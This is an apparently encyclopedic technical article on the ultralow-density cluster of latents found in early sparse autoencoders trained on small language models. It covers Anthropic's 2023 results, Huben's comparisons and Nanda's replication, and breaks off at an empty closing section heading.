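# The ultralow-density cluster in early sparse autoencoders

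## What a sparse autoencoder is and how its firing rates are plotted

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can read. Each hidden unit of the SAE, or latent, ideally responds to one recognisable thing in the text, such as Arabic script or a string of DNA letters. Papers from 2023 call latents "features" or "autoencoder neurons". Most latents respond to only a tiny share of the text, and researchers commonly check a new SAE by plotting how often each latent responds. In October 2023 researchers at the AI company Anthropic published such plots and described, beside the ordinary latents, a separate group that responded so rarely and was so hard to interpret that they named it the ultralow-density cluster. Researchers then disagreed over whether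 the group reflected something in the language model or only the way the SAE had learned.

### More concepts than neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, with one number per neuron. Anthropic's researchers studied the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in a tiny one-layer model. This MLP has 512 neurons, so its activations for each token are a point in a 512-dimensional space.

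The natural way to study such a model, looking at what text each neuron responds to, often fails because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the paper from the Anthropic work, describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

A likely reason is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, that is, its own combination of neurons. A space of 512 dimensions can hold only 512 directions at exact right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes when this happens in a small network trained to compress five inputs of unequal importance into two dimensions and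 then recover them. When all the inputs were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each input was usually zero, it represented more than two, with directions no longer at right angles. This causes interference, because one active concept looks like faint activity in its neighbours. If few concepts are active at once, though, the interference is rare and mostly small, and the network can filter small amounts out.

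Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that if at most *k* concepts are active at a time, and a simple linear readout must be able to recover each one, the number of neurons needed grows no faster than *k*² times the logarithm of the total number of concepts. For a fixed *k*, the number of concepts can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons. This proof covers only capacity, but *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that trained language models show strong superposition and that their losses follow the same rule as the toy networks.

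### How the autoencoder takes activations apart

If the superposition hypothesis is right, an activation vector is the sum of the directions of a few active concepts, each scaled by how strongly the concept is present. An SAE is trained to recover these terms from the vector without being given the concepts. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and did most of their analysis on one with 4,096 latents, eight per neuron.

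Write *x* for the activation vector of one token. The 2023 SAE passes it through three steps:

$$\bar{x} = x - b_d$$

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\,\bar{x} + b_e)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_d\,f + b_d$$

The subtraction in the opening line removes a learned vector, the decoder bias, which sits near the middle of the data. (The 2023 papers also use the term "pre-encoder bias" because the SAE adds the negative of this vector to its input.) The MLP activations in Anthropic's model are never negative, so the data lie well away from zero. Without the bias, some latents would have to fire on nearly every token to supply the common offset. Bricken and colleagues started the decoder bias at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others. Joseph Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, trained SAEs on a small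 OpenAI model from 2019 and found that this starting point seemed to help avoid latents that fire all the time and can't be interpreted.

The middle line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix *W*ₑ is the encoder direction of one latent, and multiplying by it measures how far the centred activation points in that direction. The encoder bias *b*ₑ shifts the result up or down, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. A latent fires when its output is positive. Its encoder direction and bias therefore define a flat boundary through activation space, and the latent fires on every token whose activation lies on one side. How often it fires depends on the boundary's tilt and distance from the data.

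The last line is the decoder. Each column of *W*_d is the decoder direction of one latent, a vector of length one. The SAE multiplies it by the latent's activation, adds up the results, and puts the decoder bias back. The output is the reconstruction, and training adjusts both matrices and both biases to make the following quantity small on average:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

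The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all latent activations for that token times a constant λ. An SAE with thousands of latents could reconstruct the same 512 numbers in many ways, and the penalty favours those with little total activation, which in practice means few latents. The decoder columns have a fixed length because otherwise the SAE could halve every activation and double every column, which would halve the penalty without changing the output. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the 512 entries but sum the penalty over the latents, so their values of λ do not carry over to set-ups with a different convention.

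L0, the average number of latents active per token, is the standard measure of how well the penalty has worked. In Bloom's SAEs, which have about 25,000 latents each, L0 ranged from 12 at the model's bottom layer to 71 near the top.

### Why a latent has two directions

These equations allow a latent's encoder direction to differ from its decoder direction. Many older autoencoders force the two to match, which would lose nothing if concepts were at exact right angles, but under superposition they are not. Garg and colleagues give the example of two concepts, "cat" and "happy", whose directions overlap. Suppose, in two dimensions, that "cat" adds the vector (1, 0) and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 1 gives the activation (2.6, 0.8). The dot product with the "cat" direction is 2.6, which is too high because it includes part of "happy". The dot product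 with (1, −0.75) is exactly 2, because that vector is at right angles to "happy". The best direction for detecting a concept is therefore tilted from the direction that represents it, away from neighbouring concepts.

Researchers measure the tilt between two directions by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space almost always score close to 0, typically within about 0.02 when there are 2,048 dimensions. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda (2023) trained an SAE on a model with 2,048 MLP neurons and found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between the encoder and decoder directions of its ordinary latents, which is far above chance but far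 below the 1 that identical directions would score.

Bricken and colleagues saw the tilt in three latents that all respond to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Their decoder directions were close together, but their encoder directions were further apart, which kept each latent from firing on the others' tokens. SAEs on text embeddings (vectors that summarise a whole passage) show the same pattern. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean similarity of 0.57 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions, and the more closely a latent resembled some other latent, the further its own two directions diverged. The gap varies a good deal between SAEs. For a family trained on Google's Gemma-2-9B, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average similarity near 0.8, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and much lower values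 for SAEs on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Because of this gap, two latents can share an encoder direction, and so fire on much the same tokens, but add quite different vectors to the reconstruction.

### Density and the log histogram

The density of a latent is the fraction of tokens on which its activation is above zero, measured by running a large sample of text through the model and the SAE. Densities vary widely. One latent in Anthropic's main SAE, which responds to abbreviations for the PLOS family of journals inside citations, fires on 0.02% of tokens. Other latents fire hundreds of times less often, and on an ordinary axis they would all fall into a single bar next to zero. The usual plot is therefore a histogram of the base-10 logarithms of the densities, with one entry per latent.

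On this axis, −5 stands for a density of 10⁻⁵, or one firing per 100,000 tokens, which is roughly the length of a novel. Each unit to the left means firing a tenth as often. The PLOS latent sits at about −3.7. A bar's height is the number of latents in that density range, so a thousand latents that fire once in a million tokens make as tall a bar as a thousand that fire once in a hundred. By Bloom's rule of thumb, most latents in a healthy SAE fall between −5 or −4 and −3. He considers anything above −2 suspiciously frequent, though he accepts a few such latents. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reserves "dense" for latents that fire on more than one token in ten.

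The densities of all latents add up to L0, because a latent's density is the fraction of tokens on which it fires and L0 is the average number of latents that fire per token. In the Bloom SAE with an L0 of 71, the average density is therefore about 0.3%, or −2.5 on the log axis. This is above the range where Bloom expects most latents to be. A minority of frequent latents account for much of the firing, which is easy to miss in a plot that counts every latent once.

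Some latents never fire in the sample. Researchers call a latent dead when it has not fired over some large number of tokens, but that number varies. Bricken and colleagues counted 168 dead latents among the 4,096 in their main SAE, none of which fired on any of 100 million tokens. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao and colleagues, 2024) counts a latent as dead during training after 10 million tokens without a firing. A latent with a true density of one in 20 million would more likely than not be dead by the OpenAI rule and alive by Bricken and colleagues' count. Dead latents are a practical problem because a latent that does not fire receives no gradient from either term of the loss, so ordinary training cannot revive it.

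Dead latents are also hard to plot because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The person drawing the histogram either leaves them out, gives them a separate bar, or adds a small constant to every density before taking the logarithm. Adding the constant puts all dead latents in one spike at the logarithm of that constant. A histogram in Nanda's post has such a spike at −6.5, which could be misread as many latents that each fire once in about three million tokens, when none of them had fired at all.

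### What the left edge can show

Sampling also distorts the measured densities of very rare latents. Suppose a latent's true density is 10⁻⁷, or one token in ten million, and we sample 15 million tokens, as Gao and colleagues did for their density plots. The expected number of firings is 1.5. If firings are independent, the chance of seeing none is *e*⁻¹·⁵, so about 22% of such latents would look dead. A latent that fired once would be plotted at −7.2 on the axis, and one that fired twice at −6.9. None could be plotted at the correct value of −7, because that would take 1.5 firings. The smallest nonzero density this sample can register is one in 15 million, so any rarer latent either looks dead or, if it happens to fire, is plotted too far to the right.

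With 100 million tokens, the same latent should fire about ten times. The chance of missing it altogether drops to roughly one in 22,000, and the leftmost possible value moves out to −8. With only one million tokens, the leftmost possible value would be −6, and nine in ten of these latents would seem never to fire. The left edge of a density histogram therefore depends partly on how many tokens were sampled, and two plots with different sample sizes can differ there even when the SAEs are identical. A count of zero only sets an upper limit on the density. For example, no firings in 100 million tokens is good evidence that the density is below about three in 100 million.

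In real text, the chance of missing a latent is a little higher than the formula gives, because its firings can come in clumps. A latent for DNA sequences, for example, fires many times in one document and not at all in the next ten thousand. Bricken and colleagues reduced this problem in the 100 million tokens they used for their published displays of latents by taking only ten tokens from each context.

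### The histogram as a census

People cared about the shape of these plots because it seemed to show how many concepts the model had learned. Bricken and colleagues hypothesised that language models contain many concepts spread over a wide range of densities, and that an SAE has more trouble finding the rare ones because they appear less often in its training data. They therefore judged an SAE partly by how many latents it recovered and how far left on the plot the rarest of them reached. As they made their SAEs larger, they kept finding more and rarer latents, which they took to mean that they had not exhausted the concepts in a model of only 512 neurons. The wide range they assumed fits natural data, where concept frequencies follow a power law. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data with known concepts, draws the concepts' firing rates from a power law for this reason.

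Reading the histogram as a census of the model's concepts assumes that each latent stands for one concept, but Bricken and colleagues had already found that several latents can share one. Their SAE with 512 latents had a single latent for base64, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. When a latent splits this way, the resulting latents sit further left on the histogram, although the underlying model has not changed. Density also depends on the text. The PLOS latent fires as often as it does because the Pile, the dataset Anthropic used, contains many scientific papers. Still, the census was a reasonable working picture in 2023. On that picture, the separate cluster that Bricken and colleagues found at the far left would mean that the model had a distinct class of extremely rare concepts.

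## October 2023: Anthropic finds a second group of very rare latents

### Two kinds of latent, by a different measure

A few months before Anthropic's paper, another group of researchers noticed that SAE latents came in two kinds. They compared SAEs with each other and did not look at firing rates. In artificial data with known concepts, SAEs of different sizes converge on the same directions once they have found the right ones, so agreement between SAEs trained on a real model might identify the directions that matter.

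Robert Huben (2023), in *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, used six SAEs that his colleague Hoagy Cunningham had trained on one layer of a tiny six-layer language model. The layer had 128 neurons, and the SAEs had between 256 and 8,192 latents. Huben compared every latent in a smaller SAE with each latent in a larger one and kept the highest cosine similarity. A best match of 1 means the larger SAE contains exactly the same direction.

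When Huben compared 1,024 latents with 8,192, the cosine similarities of the best matches formed one peak near 1 and another near 0.3. Unrelated directions also produce a peak near 0.3. In 128 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random vectors typically differs from zero by about 0.09, and the largest of 8,192 such values is about a third. Huben repeated the comparison with random vectors and found that, below a similarity of 0.5, the histogram for the trained SAEs was almost the same as the random one. The distance between the two was less than twice the distance between two sets of random vectors.

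Latents in the 1,024-latent SAE that had a near-perfect match in the 2,048-latent SAE usually had one in the 4,096-latent SAE too, and those without a match in one usually had none in the other. The share of latents with a good match in a larger SAE fell from more than 90% in the smallest SAE to less than 25% in the SAE with 4,096 latents. The number of matched latents still grew with size, but the number of unmatched ones grew faster. Huben suggested that the unmatched latents might be dead, might be fitting noise, or might be meaningful directions that the larger SAE had missed, but he had no evidence that favoured any of these explanations.

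*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found a similar decline when comparing SAEs trained with different random seeds. Of 512 latents, 470 (92%) had a match in a second SAE of the same size, as did 3,564 of 4,096 (87%) and 17,856 of 32,768 (54%). The largest SAEs also allowed twice as many latents to be active at once, so size may not fully explain the last drop.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) is the closest modern test of Huben's question. It compared nine SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the same text in the same order. The similarities again had two peaks. The latents with no match in any of the other eight SAEs fired least often, but some of them had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, although the latent paired with it in another SAE had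 a similarity of only 0.10. A missing match is therefore weak evidence that a latent is meaningless. These SAEs kept a fixed number of latents active and had no L1 penalty, whereas Huben's were trained with one. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between SAEs trained with the penalty.

### The histogram of run A/16

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained on far more data. They ran 40 million passages from the Pile through their one-layer model, recorded the activations of its 512 neurons on 250 tokens from each passage, and shuffled the results. Each SAE trained on 8 billion of these activation vectors, in a million steps of 8,192 vectors each, without repeating any.

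A/1 is the main SAE, with 4,096 latents, and A/16 is the run Anthropic used to illustrate the shape of the density histograms. The A/16 histogram has one peak around −7 on the log axis, or one firing in ten million tokens, and another around −5. If those rates held throughout training, a latent in the left-hand peak would fire about 800 times and one in the right-hand peak about 80,000 times. The histograms of many other runs also have two peaks.

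The left-hand peak is the ultralow-density cluster. The authors called the right-hand peak the high-density cluster, but noted that even its densities were very low in absolute terms. They thought the right-hand peak might consist of two peaks, one near −5 and one near −3, and were still investigating when they published.

In run A/1 the rare group was small. Of the 4,096 latents, 168 (4%) were dead and 292 (7%) were ultralow-density. The ultralow-density latents fired on fewer than one token in a million and had "other atypical properties". The remaining 3,636 were ordinary. But in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), members of the team recalled that most latents in very wide SAEs had ended up in the ultralow-density cluster, which made it hard to find more concepts simply by adding latents.

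Bricken and colleagues suspected that their two clusters might partly explain Huben's two peaks. Neither group tested this directly, but some evidence fits. The share of rare latents was largest in Anthropic's widest SAEs, and the share of unmatched latents grew with size in Huben's. Anthropic's 2024 note also describes a replication by Neel Nanda in which the decoder directions of the rare latents were indistinguishable from random ones. Random directions would give best matches near 0.3, where Huben found his lower peak. The rare latents may still account for only some of the unmatched ones, since Huben did not record how often his latents fired.

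### How well the authors knew that the rare latents were meaningless

The claim that the two clusters differ in interpretability rests on informal inspection. Bricken and colleagues wrote that "anecdotally" almost all latents in the main mode were interpretable and almost none in the ultralow-density cluster were. They also ran a more careful test, in which co-author Adam Jermyn rated latents and neurons on a scale that went up to 14, without knowing which he was looking at. He rated latents separately at several levels of activation, and the median rating was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. But the team had first removed the dead and ultralow-density latents, so these ratings cover only the other 3,636.

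They also had Anthropic's Claude model write explanations of latents from examples and then use them to predict the latents' activations on new text. This automated test also left out the rare latents. It would have been hard to run on them because, for each latent, it needed 34 examples of text that activated the latent to write the explanation and another 30 to test it. A latent in the rare peak of A/16 fires too seldom to supply that many, even over 100 million tokens.

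*Towards Monosemanticity* also gives some reason to doubt first impressions, as it describes several cases in which a latent made no sense until the researchers looked more closely. Of the three base64 latents in A/1, one preferred letters and another preferred digits, but the third seemed to follow no rule. The researchers noticed that it responded strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces, and then found that it fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. It is harder to believe that they misjudged nearly every latent in a large cluster in the same way, especially as those latents also had unusual weights.

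### Separating the clusters with three statistics

In many of the early small experiments, the two peaks were far enough apart to separate the two groups of latents by density alone. In runs with many latents and a strong L1 penalty, the peaks often overlapped, so any density cutoff would have put some latents in the wrong group. Bricken and colleagues therefore plotted each latent by its density, its encoder bias, and the dot product of its encoder and decoder directions. In this plot, the main group was clearly separate even when the peaks overlapped in the histogram.

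A latent with a large negative encoder bias fires only on activations that have a very large component along its encoder direction. Two latents can have the same density but quite different biases, because one may have a high threshold while the other responds to something that rarely appears in the text.

The dot product compares what a latent detects with what it adds to the reconstruction. Suppose the centred activation is *a* times the latent's decoder direction *d*. If *w* is the encoder direction, the encoder computes *a*(*w*·*d*) plus the bias. For an accurate reconstruction, this should be close to *a*, so *w*·*d* should be close to 1, or slightly more if the bias is negative. In the earlier example, the directions for detecting and representing "cat" have a cosine similarity of only 0.8, but their dot product is exactly 1. A useful latent can therefore tilt its encoder away from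 neighbouring concepts and still have a dot product close to 1.

In the plotted run, the dot products of ordinary latents clustered tightly around 1, while those of the rare latents spread widely on both sides of 0. The rare latents also had strongly negative biases. A latent with a dot product near 0 responds to one direction but adds an unrelated one to the output. A latent with a negative dot product adds something opposed to what made it fire. Such a latent could still reduce the error, because the activations that trigger it contain other directions. But it does not behave as if it detects a concept and then reconstructs it, which is better evidence against the rare latents than the impression that the text activating them made no sense.

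Researchers still use a version of this test. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, counted a latent as alive only if the cosine similarity between its encoder and decoder directions was above 0.1. Their SAEs were trained with an extra penalty on large weights, which made most latents in one design collapse to zero. The similarities fell into two groups so distinct that the exact threshold hardly mattered. However, their automated procedure found no valid explanation for 115 of 300 latents drawn at random from the 1,699 that passed in one SAE.

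### Resampling dead latents

Anthropic's researchers were already trying to revive latents that died during training, using a procedure they called neuron resampling ("neuron" here means an SAE latent).

At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, Bricken and colleagues looked for dead latents, meaning those that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They then computed the SAE's loss on a random set of 819,200 activation vectors. For each dead latent, they drew one of these vectors with probability proportional to the square of its loss, scaled it to length one, and made it the latent's new decoder direction. The latent therefore restarted pointing at something the SAE was reconstructing badly.

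They set the encoder direction to the same vector, scaled to a fifth of the average encoder length among living latents, and set the encoder bias to zero. The latent would therefore fire only weakly at first, and only on inputs like the one they had drawn, so it would disturb the rest of the SAE as little as possible. Finally, they cleared the optimiser's records of past gradients for these weights, because those records belonged to the latent's old direction. (The optimiser is the algorithm that updates the weights.)

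Resampling dead latents lowered the total loss and increased the number of latents in the main mode. It worked better than leaving dead latents alone or giving them fresh random weights. But it caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training broke down when the researchers resampled too often. They did not rigorously test each of their training changes in isolation, because they had introduced them at different times and the changes could affect one another.

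The timing of resampling may explain why it did not remove the ultralow-density cluster. In 12,500 steps an SAE processes about 102 million activation vectors. A latent with a density of one in ten million should fire about ten times in that period, so it would almost never count as dead. Even a latent with a density of one in 100 million would have only slightly more than a one-in-three chance of being resampled. The last round came a tenth of the way through training, so a latent that stopped firing after that was not resampled.

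### Why the authors called the cluster an artifact

Longer training killed more of the ultralow-density latents. Bricken and colleagues concluded that some latents were effectively dead even though they still fired occasionally. Counting only latents that never fired would miss these, which was one reason the researchers preferred to judge an SAE by the number of latents in its main mode.

The result is also evidence against the idea that the cluster represents rare concepts in the language model. If these latents had been slowly learning such concepts, extra training should have helped them by giving them more examples. This evidence is not decisive, because the authors also listed too many training steps as a general cause of dead latents, along with a learning rate that is too high and batches that are too small. So longer training could in principle kill some useful latents too.

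The researchers concluded that the cluster "appears to be an artifact of the autoencoder training process" and not a property of the language model. They had not found its source, and were still looking for ways to prevent the rare latents or to detect and filter them automatically. The weights and the effect of longer training supported this conclusion, but the researchers had not run the rare latents through the tests they used to show that ordinary latents reflected the model. In one of these tests, they trained a second language model from a different random seed and looked for matching latents in an SAE trained on it. The typical latent in A/1 had a counterpart whose activations correlated with its own at 0.72. They also checked that ordinary latents affected the model's predictions in ways that fitted their apparent meaning.

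The published paper included a comment from Nanda, who leaned toward the opposite view. In his replication, the rare latents shared an encoder direction that reappeared across random seeds, and he took this as a sign that it was "a true thing about the model".

### Using the histogram to tune training

The question mattered because Anthropic's researchers used density histograms to decide how to train their SAEs. Most machine learning projects can judge a model by a single number, such as its loss on new data, but a low loss does not mean that an SAE's latents are interpretable. Bricken and colleagues had hoped to use the total information needed to describe the SAE and its data, with less being better, but this measure did not generally agree with their judgement of interpretability. Some SAEs with hundreds of latents active per token scored better than sparser ones because their reconstructions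 were more accurate.

Anthropic's researchers therefore combined several ways of judging their SAEs. They read examples to see whether the latents made sense, checked the reconstruction loss, and tried methods on artificial data where they knew the right answer. They also used two figures from the density histogram, the number of recovered latents and the lowest density. They could get both quickly after each experiment, and in their experience these figures tracked the subjective quality of an SAE reasonably well.

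Including the ultralow-density cluster would distort both the latent count and the lowest density. In A/1, 3,928 latents fired at least once, but only 3,636 of these were outside the cluster. In the widest SAEs, most latents were in the cluster, so a simple count would have been far too high. In A/16, the rare peak is at a density a hundred times lower than the main one, so including it would make the SAE seem to have found far rarer concepts than it had.

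The researchers used this guide to choose a learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Lower learning rates, given enough steps, produced a lower loss and more "real" latents, meaning those in the histogram's main mode. Gradually reducing the rate during training brought no further gain. The method's weakness was that the link between the histogram and interpretability depended on the informal inspection described above. A training change could enlarge the main mode without making the SAE a better description of the language model, and the histogram alone would not reveal this.

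Anthropic's researchers wrote that there was still much they did not understand about the distribution of densities, which kept it from being a clear signal of progress. They also described themselves as "wandering in the dark" to some extent, because they had no systematic way to tell whether the latents they extracted were good.

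## October 2023: a replication finds one shared encoder direction

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, had discussed the work with its authors before they published it. He trained his own SAEs on a different one-layer model, found a cluster of rare latents there too, and examined their weights. He released his code and two of the trained SAEs, so readers could check some of his measurements and add their own.

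### The set-up

Nanda's replication used gelu-1l, a public one-layer language model with 2,048 MLP neurons, trained on 22 billion tokens, 80% from web pages and 20% from Python code. The neurons use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that can output slightly negative values. Nanda's SAE had 16,384 latents, or eight per neuron, the same ratio as in Anthropic's run A/1. His first few attempts failed because he set the L1 penalty too high and almost every latent died. With an L1 coefficient of 0.003, an SAE trained on 2 billion tokens in about 12 hours on a single graphics card.

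He could not store the activations for 2 billion tokens, so he could not shuffle them all together as Anthropic's researchers had. Instead, he kept a buffer of activations from 1.5 million 128-token passages, drew shuffled batches from it, and refilled it whenever it was half empty. Tokens from the same passage therefore rarely shared a batch but often appeared in neighbouring ones, which he thought might still cause some problems.

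Nanda's training code also had a bug that let the decoder directions drift from their intended length of one. It removed the part of each update that ran along the direction but did not reset the length afterwards. A step at right angles to a vector makes it slightly longer, and over many steps the lengths grew unevenly. Nanda warned that this may have affected his other results. The bug matters least for comparisons of direction, since cosine similarity ignores length.

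Anthropic's main findings held up. Of the first eight latents he looked at outside the rare cluster, six seemed interpretable. One fired on headlines in title case, and another fired on phrases such as "and I" and made "'ll" more likely as the next token. To test the SAE as a whole, he replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. On a scale where the intact model scores 100% and the model with its MLP set to zero scores 0%, the SAE scored 92%. Replacing the activations with their average scored 25%.

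### A much larger cluster

About 60% of the latents, or some 9,800, formed a separate group with densities below 10⁻⁴. The other 40% looked ordinary. Nanda found no dead latents at all. The rare share was far larger than in A/1, and the two SAEs differed in many ways:

| | SAE on gelu-1l | Run A/1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the MLP | 2,048 (GELU) | 512 (ReLU) |
| Latents | 16,384 | 4,096 |
| Training tokens | 2 billion | 8 billion |
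| Which latents restart | those with density below 10⁻⁵ | those with no firing in 12,500 steps |
| When | every 120 million tokens | four times, in the first tenth of training |
| New weights | random | aimed at badly reconstructed inputs |
| Dead latents | none | 4% |
| Rare latents | about 60%, below 10⁻⁴ | 7%, below 10⁻⁶ |

Nanda suspected that so many of his latents were in the cluster because he gave restarted latents fresh random weights. He called this the lazy route, and Bricken and colleagues had found it inferior. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* (2023), a set of quick experiments on the same gelu-1l model, also found it worse. Random restarts made SAEs with about 131,000 latents slightly sparser but lowered the prediction score a lot. That fits Nanda's guess, since restarted latents that never become useful could end up in the cluster. But the experiments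 measured L0 and the prediction score, not the number of rare latents, and most runs used only 245 million tokens. The size of his SAE may also have contributed. It was four times as wide as A/1, and Anthropic's widest SAEs also had most of their latents in the cluster.

### How the cluster moved during training

Most of the rare latents in the finished SAE had densities between 10⁻⁴·⁵ and 10⁻⁴, or one firing in every 10,000 to 32,000 tokens. They fired roughly 300 to 1,000 times as often as latents at the left-hand peak of Anthropic's run A/16, near 10⁻⁷. They also fired more often than latents at the right-hand peak, near 10⁻⁵, which Anthropic counted as ordinary. Almost none of them would have been ultralow-density by the cutoff that Bricken and colleagues used for A/1.

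Part of the reason is the restart rule. In 120 million tokens, a latent at the threshold of 10⁻⁵ fires 1,200 times, and one at 10⁻⁷ fires about 12 times. Any latent like those in Anthropic's left-hand peak would have lost its weights at the next check. Nanda set the threshold above zero because he had few dead latents and the very rare ones looked meaningless. He acknowledged that this also stopped his SAE from learning any concept that rare.

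For most of training, the rule kept catching the rare latents. At around 1.6 billion tokens, near the thirteenth check, their densities began to rise. At some point they crossed 10⁻⁵, and the code no longer recognised them as latents to restart. When training stopped at 2 billion tokens they were still a distinct group and still drifting upwards. (The spike of latents that never fired in one of his histograms probably shows an earlier stage of training, since he found no dead latents.)

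Nanda called the change a seeming phase transition and gave no cause. As far as he could tell from saved copies of the SAE, the rise began only late in training. The restart rule, which resets features below the threshold and spares those above it, does not seem enough to explain this, because under that rule the region just above the threshold should have filled up a little at every check.

The drift also conflicts with Anthropic's experience, in which longer training killed more of the rare latents, but the two results are hard to compare. A latent that was last restarted at the thirteenth check had trained on only about 440 million tokens by the end, while Anthropic's SAEs trained on 8 billion, with no restarts after the first tenth of training. Nanda's cluster had trained only briefly, and he did not continue training to see how it would change.

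### One encoder direction, scattered decoder directions

Nanda averaged the encoder directions of the rare latents and compared each latent's encoder direction with the average. The cosine similarity was above 0.95 for 97.5% of them. If two latents each have a similarity of 0.95 with the average and their remaining parts are unrelated, their similarity with each other is about 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90. An ordinary latent's encoder direction differs a good deal from its own decoder direction, so by that standard thousands of latents were detecting nearly the same thing.

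They did differ in the length of their encoder vectors, which fell into two groups for reasons he could not explain. Length and bias together decide how easily such a latent fires. Let *u* be the shared direction, and let latent *i* have an encoder vector of length *s*ᵢ along it and a bias *b*ᵢ. Then the latent fires when

$$u\cdot\bar{x} > -\frac{b_i}{s_i}$$

Each latent has its own threshold on a common scale, so a latent with a higher threshold fires on a subset of the tokens that activate one with a lower threshold. A token far enough along the scale activates all of them. Nanda found a token on which 95% of the rare latents, about 9,300, fired at once. Because their densities are 10⁻⁴ or less, fewer than one of them fires on an average token, so independent latents would not fire together in such numbers.

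Nanda found that the decoder directions of the ultralow-density latents, unlike their encoder directions, varied widely, and that a single direction explained very little of the variation. The decoder directions of the ordinary latents do have some structure. One reader of the post computed the similarities between them and found a variance of 0.002, four times what random directions would give, although Nanda thought the numbers were too small to mean much.

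This combination is a very inefficient way to rebuild an activation. Suppose that 9,300 latents fire together, each with activation *a*, and add vectors of length one in random directions. Random vectors mostly cancel, so the sum has a length of only about √9,300 × *a*, or 96*a*. The L1 penalty charges for every activation separately, so it comes to 9,300*a*. A single latent pointing along the sum could add the same vector for about a hundredth of the penalty. (The bug in the decoder lengths changes the exact figures but not the scale of the waste.)

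Another reader objected more simply that latents firing on the same inputs should need only one output vector, and that if they were useful, it was odd to find only one such group. Nanda answered that latents with different biases fire on slightly different tokens, and that the encoder directions were very similar but not identical, so the small differences might matter. A latent with a similarity of 0.95 to the average has a leftover part about 31% as long as the whole vector. But Nanda had not found that this leftover part did anything, and he said he was confused.

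A further check used the weights Nanda had released to make the same plot that Anthropic had used to separate the clusters. The dot products between encoder and decoder directions looked very much like Anthropic's, with the rare latents spread on both sides of 0, as one shared encoder direction and thousands of random decoder directions would produce. Anthropic's rare latents had strongly negative biases, but the biases of Nanda's rare latents were no more negative than those of his ordinary latents, so bias cannot be why they fired so rarely.

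Finally, Nanda removed the whole cluster, and the prediction score fell from 92% to 91%. The score is an average over all tokens, so even a good latent that fires on one token in 20,000 can hardly change it. But the cluster had 9,800 latents, and if each had represented its own rare concept, removing them all should have lowered the score by more than one point.

### Looking for a meaning

To find out what the shared direction detected, Nanda looked at the texts on which the average rare latent fired most strongly, but saw no clear pattern. Small edits that should not have changed a text's meaning also lowered the activation, so the direction was probably not tracking the text's subject.

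He then found that the direction was spread over many neurons, rather than concentrated on a few that he could have studied directly. The same was true of the decoder directions of about 92% of the ordinary latents. The direction's effect on the model's output did not help explain it either. In a one-layer model, a direction in the MLP feeds almost straight into the scores for the next token, and a meaningful latent usually raises the scores of a recognisable set of tokens. This direction did not raise the scores of any small set of tokens, although it showed some correlation with tokens that begin with a space.

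Nanda tested whether the shared direction reflected some simple statistical fact about the activations. He compared it with the average activation and with the singular vectors, the directions along which the activations vary most. He also checked whether it responded to activations that were unusually large overall. None of these explained it. A commenter asked whether the cause might be that GELU cuts off almost everything below zero, so that the activations crowd into one corner of the space. Nanda replied that he liked the idea, but that the comparison with the average activation had not shown much.

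### A second random seed

Nanda trained another SAE on the same language model with a different random seed, and it also developed a cluster of rare latents with a shared encoder direction. The cosine similarity between the two clusters' average directions was 0.96, which suggests that the direction was not an accident of one SAE's random starting weights.

Two SAEs could not match this closely by chance in 2,048 dimensions. Nanda took the match as a sign that the direction reflected something about the language model, contrary to what Bricken and colleagues had concluded. Their evidence gave no reason to expect two SAEs to settle on the same direction.

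But the second seed changed only the SAE's random choices, while the language model, the kind of text and the training recipe stayed the same. The result therefore shows that the direction does not depend on the seed, but it leaves open whether the direction comes from something the model represents or from a systematic effect of the recipe on these activations. Bricken and colleagues had looked for ordinary latents in a second language model, but Nanda did not do this for the shared direction.

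In the summary of his post he wrote that the direction is true of the model, but in the body he wrote that the SAE was probably finding "something true about the autoencoder". In the comments he settled on a mixture of the two, a strange artifact of training that was picking up some strange property of transformers. He called the agreement between seeds "by far the weirdest result", and it kept him from dismissing the cluster as entirely an artifact.

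### Forbidding the direction

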